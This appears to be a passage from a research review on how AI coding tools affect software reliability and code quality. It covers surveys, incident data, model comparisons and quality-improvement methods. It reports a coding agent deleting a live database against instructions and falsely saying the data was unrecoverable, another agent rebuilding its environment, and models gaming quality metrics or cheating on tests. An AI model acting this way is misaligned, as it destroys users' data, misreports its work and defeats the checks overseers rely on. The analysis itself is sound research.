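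Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They measure how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of this work with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At 0, extra code can't make up for it at all. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights for illustration, looks like this:

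output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Code, human work and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output could not exceed 1.26.

This bottleneck limits how many new faults reach users, since unreleased code can't fail in production. But it also makes releases larger. If the same multiples applied to a single project, each release would contain about 2.2 times as many commits (2.8/1.3). When a large release fails, developers have to search through more changes to find the cause.

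The study measures quality only indirectly. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of them may have been poor, or good ones may have been hard to find among so many others. The data also exclude companies' internal software, where failures may do just as much harm.

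### DORA's surveys of delivery stability

The longest-running evidence on failed releases comes from DORA, a research program at Google that surveyed thousands of software professionals every year. One of its main measures is the change failure rate, the share of deployments (new versions of a program put into use) that go wrong and need a repair.

In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% reduction in delivery stability and a 1.5% reduction in throughput, which measures how much software teams deliver and how fast. But it was also associated with a 3.4% increase in code quality, according to Google Cloud. The 7.2% is a change in DORA's stability measure and does not mean that an extra 7.2% of deployments failed.

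By 2025, 90% of DORA's respondents used AI at work (RedMonk, 2025), and AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput. It was still associated with lower stability, which Google Cloud (2025) attributes to weak testing and slow feedback that become exposed when the number of changes increases. DORA had changed its measures since 2024, so the surveys can't show whether the link with lower stability grew stronger or weaker.

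People who used AI more reported both better code and less stable delivery. Larger deployments are a likely reason for the instability. Laura Tacho of the developer-analytics company DX, quoted by InfoQ (2024), said "AI introduces risk, but not because of garbage code". She attributed the risk to developers putting more into each change.

A simple calculation supports her. If every change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment with five changes fails 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). If AI lowers that chance to 0.8% but the team puts ten changes into each deployment, 7.7% of deployments fail (1 − 0.992¹⁰). The change failure rate rises by more than half even though each change is safer. Splitting the work into smaller deployments would remove that increase.

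Coelho reports that there is no 2026 result because Google stopped running the annual survey. DORA did publish a 2026 report on the financial return from AI. Its sample calculation raises the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, but this increase is an assumption rather than a finding (InfoQ, 2026).

Kodus' *DORA 2026* uses an imaginary company to show how deployment volume and failure rate combine. The company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failed deployments therefore rise from 2.5 a year to 3.36, an increase of 34%. Each failure takes four hours to repair and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, so the additional 0.86 failures cost $344,000 a year. If the failure rate had stayed at 5%, the extra deployments would still have increased failures by 12%.

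DX's data for 2026 show that many companies' change failure rates now swing by as much as 3 percentage points around a typical rate of 4%. DX concludes that AI amplified these swings but did not create them. Wider swings don't necessarily mean a higher average failure rate, since some companies may be improving while others get worse.

All the DORA results are correlations based on what people reported about their own teams. Companies that adopt AI fastest may also release most hastily, with or without it. Still, the association between AI adoption and stability had the same direction in two surveys in a row, even though the association with throughput reversed, so the stability result is probably not due to chance.

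### Faros AI's incident figures

The most alarming numbers come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering work, so it benefits when companies worry about problems they can't see. It used records from the tools of about 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

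| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

Faros AI's headline finding, that incidents per pull request more than tripled, is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, pull requests must have fallen by 54% (1.58/3.43 = 0.46). But pull requests per developer rose by 16%. If the number of developers had stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36% (1.58/1.16 = 1.36).

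The bug figures are much more consistent with each other, since 1.54/1.16 is a 33% increase per pull request, close to the reported 29%. The incident figures may come from different groups of companies, because Faros AI included any measure for which at least six companies had data. A few teams that started with almost no incidents could also have produced very large percentage increases. The 58% is therefore safer to quote than the 243%, although it has problems too.

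Like GitClear, Faros AI had no comparison group without AI, so other changes over the two years, such as better incident reporting, may look like effects of AI. It also reported only statistically significant relationships, which leaves out measures that didn't clearly change.

The company's data don't establish its claim that the root problem is bad code rather than overstretched review. Pull requests got 51% larger while bugs per pull request rose by 29%, so there were roughly 15% fewer bugs per changed line (1.29/1.51 = 0.85). Review comments per pull request rose by 25%, so there were also fewer comments per line, even though AI reviewers tend to comment a lot. These are rough calculations from averages, but they fit too much code and too little scrutiny at least as well as they fit worse code.

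Faros AI and DORA also disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA found that strong testing and fast feedback protect teams from the harm, while Faros AI reports that teams with mature practices got worse just as much as others. Records from tools are better than opinions for counting incidents, but neither organization changed teams' practices and observed the result, so the disagreement remains open.

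### Incidents with a documented cause

Incident reports can show how AI contributes to a failure, but not how often it does. They describe several ways this happens, and faulty AI-written code is only one of them.

The best-known case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which lets people create and run programs in a web browser. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that hold live data.

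The deletion was a serious failure of an AI product, but it did not require any faulty AI-written code. The agent had permission to run a destructive command on live data. A human employee with the same access could have made the same mistake, which is why many companies kept development and live databases apart long before AI. Someone who vibe codes an application may not know about this precaution, so the tool has to provide it.

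Amazon had a similar case in December 2025, according to the Financial Times. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions and said it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

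Amazon's shopping site and app were down for nearly six hours in March 2026 after a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about a series of incidents, and that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed incorrect advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document.

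The note and the reply can both be true, because a change that a person makes on an AI tool's advice is "AI-assisted" even if the person writes all the code. Amazon has the records to know what happened, but it also sells AI coding tools and would not want customers to blame them, and outsiders can't check its account. So the retail outages are poor evidence that AI-written code brings down large websites, although they were widely taken as evidence of it.

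The outages of November 2026 are even weaker evidence. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and no public evidence ties any of the others to AI-written code.

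AI may have contributed indirectly. Organizations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this work. Any security patch can contain a fault, so an organization that installs several times as many patches, with less time to test each one, should expect more failures even if people wrote every patch.

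None of these cases is a large outage that investigators traced to a faulty line of AI-written code. Smaller faults of that kind exist, such as the undefined variable that stayed in Firecrawl for 42 days. Large ones may also exist without being publicly known, because companies rarely publish which change caused an outage and even more rarely say who or what wrote it.

### Why surveys about "AI-caused" outages are weak evidence

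Companies publish little, and asking them whether AI has ever caused an outage in their systems yields answers that are hard to use. The Replit deletion, the bad advice at Amazon and the rushed security patches could all count as "caused by AI", depending on how a respondent reads the question. Respondents may also not know which code AI wrote.

A more basic problem is that a high number would prove very little. Suppose AI writes half of a company's changes, and they are exactly as safe as the other half. If faulty changes cause four outages a year, the chance that AI wrote at least one of the four changes is

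1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

In a survey of such companies, 94% could truthfully report an outage from AI-written code in the past year, even though AI had not made any change riskier. If AI wrote 90% of the changes, nearly all the companies could report one. The percentage would rise every year as AI wrote more code, which would look like a decline in quality.

People also have reasons to slant their answers. An engineer may prefer to blame the tool for a mistake, and a manager who bought the tool may be reluctant to fault it.

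A company could get a much better answer from its own records by identifying the change that triggered each outage and checking whether AI wrote it. If AI wrote 60% of all changes and 60% of those that triggered outages, its changes would be no riskier than people's. If it wrote 80% of those that triggered outages, its changes would be about 2.7 times as likely as people's to trigger one ((80/60) ÷ (20/40) = 2.67). The company would still need to compare changes of similar size and difficulty, and to have enough outages that the difference was unlikely to be luck.

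## Do better models and methods raise the quality of the code?

A team can merge more changes without causing more failures if each change contains fewer faults. Much of the evidence on faults in AI-written code comes from older models, so the faults may disappear as models improve. If they don't, developers may still find ways to get better code from the same models.

### Thirteen models compared

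Besides reviewing 628 studies, Kadam ran a large experiment. Part of it covers thirteen models available in October 2026, from fairly small ones that anyone can download to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. It compares the quality of the code each model writes in one attempt with the share of programming-contest problems the model can solve. The contests took place after July 1, 2026, too late for the models to have trained on the problems.

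The table shows the four models that Kadam studied most closely. The efficiency score compares the number of processor instructions a program executes with the number that reference solutions execute, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Web applications that work and are secure | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 21.4 | 59% | 78.1 |
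| Gemma 4 31B | 28% | 26.5 | 33% | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23% | 28.9 | 30% | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22% | 29.2 | 26% | 79.4 |

Across all thirteen models, success in the contests had a correlation of −0.96 with maintainability issues per line, but only 0.22 with the efficiency score. More capable models wrote cleaner and safer code, but not faster, probably because training on tests rewards a correct answer whether it takes one millisecond or ten.

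The improvement in maintainability is smaller than the correlation suggests. Opus 5.5 solved more than three times as many contest problems as gpt-oss-120b, but its code had only 27% fewer maintainability issues per line. Part of the correlation also comes from the gap between the three weakest models, which solved 22% to 28% of the problems, and the other ten, which solved 41% to 70%.

Kadam, the paper's only author, works for Cerby, which paid for the research. The paper discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 screened the review's literature and extracted its data. An engineer who couldn't see Claude's decisions checked a sample and agreed with 91% of those based on titles and abstracts and 80% of those based on full texts. Claude also scored the readability of code in the experiment, including its own. The main pattern doesn't depend on Claude's scores, because a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked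 the models in a similar order and the security results come from running attacks.

### From one release to the next

Finding out whether each new release improves on the last requires comparing successive releases, not just models on sale at the same time. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven model families through three releases each. They collected 100 attempts by each of 32 models at 119 short tasks in five programming languages. They ran every program on normal inputs and then on an attack, and measured the gap between the share that worked and the share that both worked and resisted the attack.

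Every model family narrowed this gap on at least one of the two main measures, but none closed it. The gap for OpenAI's models shrank by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then stopped shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 months after GPT-5, still had a gap of 13 points.

Google's gap barely changed, from about 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell from roughly 45% (31/69) to 30% (28/94).

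Some flaws became more common because the newer models wrote more ambitious code. In one task, a program has to search a text for a pattern, and the user supplies both. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treated the pattern as a regular expression, a notation that can describe far more complicated patterns. Some regular expressions take extremely long to run on certain texts, so an attacker can supply a pattern and a text that make the program hang.

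Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, tests new models on more than 4,000 Java tasks. Its results are similarly uneven. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, compare two successive OpenAI models:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 151 | 143 |
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 17.05 | 17.60 |
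| Bugs per million lines | 504 | 724 |
| Vulnerabilities per million lines | 68 | 197 |
| Most severe vulnerabilities per million lines | 18 | 9 |

Each model wrote only about 0.7 million lines, so the fall in the most severe vulnerabilities, from about 13 to 7, could easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise in total vulnerabilities from about 48 to 148. Most of that rise came from two categories, weak cryptographic settings and unsafe handling of system resources. A few new coding patterns, repeated across many programs, would be enough to cause it.

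Anthropic's models had mixed results too. According to Sonar's *The intelligence paradox*, the share of tasks passed fell from 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.4% with Opus 4.6, and the number of issues per line rose. Sonar's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the next version passed about as many tasks with 40% less code. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Sonar found that correctness improved and bugs and vulnerabilities per line fell, but code smells per line rose.

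No model was best at everything in Sarkar's earlier comparison, *New data on code quality*. GPT-5.2's code had the fewest of the most severe vulnerabilities, at 16 per million lines, but the most concurrency faults, at 470 per million.

Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if every new model's code seems to need checking. The tasks are also probably a poor measure of how much models have improved, because Opus 4.5 passed more of them than the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

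Stronger models can also produce more issues in total but fewer per line. Another paper called *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 65,663 Python solutions to contest-style problems by 73 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Models that solved more of the problems tended to write longer and more complex programs. On HumanEval's simpler problems, the better models' code tended to have fewer warnings instead.

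Length explains part of this. Correct solutions by one of the models, Qwen3-235B, averaged 5.2 warnings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones. But the hard problems needed much longer programs, and warnings per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34.

Large increases in model capability have made AI-written code cleaner and safer per line, but a single upgrade can bring back a flaw that the previous version avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

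### Write it four times and keep the best

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for getting better code from a given model. About three-quarters of the results in Kadam's review show an improvement in the quality the method was meant to improve. But many methods call the model several times, and the studies often compare them with a single call, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts.

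Kadam therefore compared the methods with a very simple way to spend the same number of calls, known as best-of-n. With four calls, it works like this:

1. The model writes four versions of the program from the same prompt.
2. A script runs the example tests given in the prompt and discards versions that fail.
3. Static analysis tools check the remaining versions, and the script adds up their warnings, giving some more weight than others.
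4. The script keeps the version with the lowest total.

The other methods had the same budget. In self-correction, the model writes a program, criticizes it and revises it. The reviewer-agent method works the same way, except that the criticism comes from a separate conversation in which the model plays the reviewer. An analyzer loop gives the model the warnings and asks it to fix them, keeping a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. Kadam also tested adding a general request for quality to the prompt, then generating four versions and ranking them as in best-of-n.

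These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Readability score (out of 5) | Web applications that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 21.4 | 4.30 | 58.5% |
| Asking for quality | 20.0 | 4.42 | 55.1% |
| Self-correction | 20.5 | 4.31 | 59.5% |
| Reviewer agent | 17.8 | 4.47 | 60.6% |
| Best-of-n | 15.3 | 4.73 | 60.5% |
| Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 4.53 | 61.5% |

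All the methods produced fewer issues than a single call, but only the analyzer loop produced fewer than best-of-n. The issue count favors the analyzer loop and best-of-n because they use the same kind of warnings to revise or choose the code. Kadam therefore also compared the methods on four measures that best-of-n doesn't use: complexity, readability and two security tests. Testing four models on four measures gave 16 comparisons for each method. In 13 to 16 of them, best-of-n did better than self-correction, the reviewer agent or asking for quality, or the difference was within the margin of error.

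The methods that revise code often stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls on average, so the budgets were less equal in practice, and these methods might have done better if they had continued. Two people also rated samples of the code on a five-point scale and found little difference, with every method's average within 0.2 points of best-of-n.

### Asking for better code

With only one call to the model, asking for quality increased maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines across all four models. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, but their complexity and readability scores hardly changed.

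Instructions can still help. Every prompt in the experiment, including the plain one, already contained a specific requirement, such as a naming rule or a length limit, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a general request. More specific requests have worked much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more classes in its board game when given detailed design advice, and one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in another test.

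### Sixty-six published methods

Kadam then compared best-of-n with 66 published methods, chosen for their frequent citations or large reported gains. All ran on Gemma 4 31B. On the main measure of the quality each method was meant to improve, 1 beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than that margin, and the other 43 were within it.

Even the one success may be luck. With a 95% margin of error, a method that is exactly as good as best-of-n has a 2.5% chance of appearing clearly better, so 66 such methods would produce one or two of these false successes on average (66 × 0.025 = 1.65).

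Of the 66 methods, 51 did better than a single call to the model, but most of that gain could be had by generating a few more versions and keeping the best one. Small real advantages may also have gone undetected in some of the 43 close results, because the margin of error on the main security test was typically about 6 percentage points.

Best-of-n uses several times as many calls, and with the two Gemma models it solved fewer problems from one older set as it generated more versions. The comparison also covers only one medium-sized model writing mostly short functions, so it was unlikely to reveal any benefit from a method that helps an agent find its way around a large project.

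### Gaming the score

The analyzer loop removed more than 60% of the maintainability issues with each of Kadam's four main models, but with all four, its code scored lower for readability than the code from best-of-n. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 large programming tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 75% in a single run and 66% with the analyzer loop.

An analyzer's warnings are only a proxy for what people want from code. In ordinary code, fewer warnings may well indicate more careful work. But when a model has to reduce the number of warnings, any change that removes one counts as success, whether or not it improves the program.

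The invoice function for the online shop, for example, discarded errors and pasted the customer's name into a system command. Deleting the lines that save the invoice would remove both warnings. The function would still pass a test that checked only whether it returned the right total, but it would no longer save invoices.

Several cases in Kadam's review are almost this extreme:

- A program that was effectively empty scored 100% on a maintainability index, with no code smells.
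- A model that researchers trained only to raise quality scores learned to write empty programs or just comments.
- Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that a model had made to satisfy CodeQL.

Tests can prevent the worst of this, but a model can game tests too. On a benchmark designed to detect cheating, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks. Results are more reliable when researchers require the code to pass tests and then judge its quality with a measure that was not used to produce it. Few do both, and only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve. In the rest, a method that made code more secure could have made it unreadable without anyone noticing.

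### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification is the strongest way to trust code that nobody reads. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test covers only one. A small, trusted program checks each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Here is a tiny example in Lean, a language for programs and proofs:

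```lean
def discounted (price discount : Nat) : Nat := price - discount

theorem never_dearer (price discount : Nat) :
    discounted price discount ≤ price := by
  unfold discounted
  omega
```

The first line calculates a discounted price. `Nat` means a whole number that can't be negative, so a discount larger than the price gives 0. The theorem is the specification that the discounted price is never higher than the original. The last two lines are the proof, and `omega` is a built-in procedure for this kind of arithmetic. If the programmer had typed a plus instead of a minus, Lean would reject the proof.

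The same approach works for proofs far too long to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

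A version with 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the first, followed on November 25. It is no more correct than the first; the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Software, like a mathematical proof, can be correct and still bloated. Proving a program correct wouldn't stop it from containing repeated code or having most of its logic in one huge function, as often happens when agents extend their own code. Bloat matters more in software than in mathematics because programs have to change after they are written. When a team changes its program, a person or a model has to update the proof too. If models can do that easily, untidy code may matter less than it does now.

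The main limit, as with Djinnlang, is that a proof covers only what is in the specification. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but most software starts with a much vaguer request.

It is also easy to write a specification that is true but too weak. The theorem about discounts would still hold if the function always returned 0, so a verified program could charge customers nothing. A second requirement, that the customer pays exactly the price minus the discount, could fix that, but neither requirement specifies who qualifies for a discount. Security is even harder to specify, because people have to think of the danger first. A proof that a password check accepts only the right password would not rule out the timing difference that revealed usernames in an agent's version of Django's check.

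A model can draft the specification and point out cases that people forgot. Someone who knows the shop's rules still has to read the draft, because Lean can't check whether the specification is what the shop wanted.
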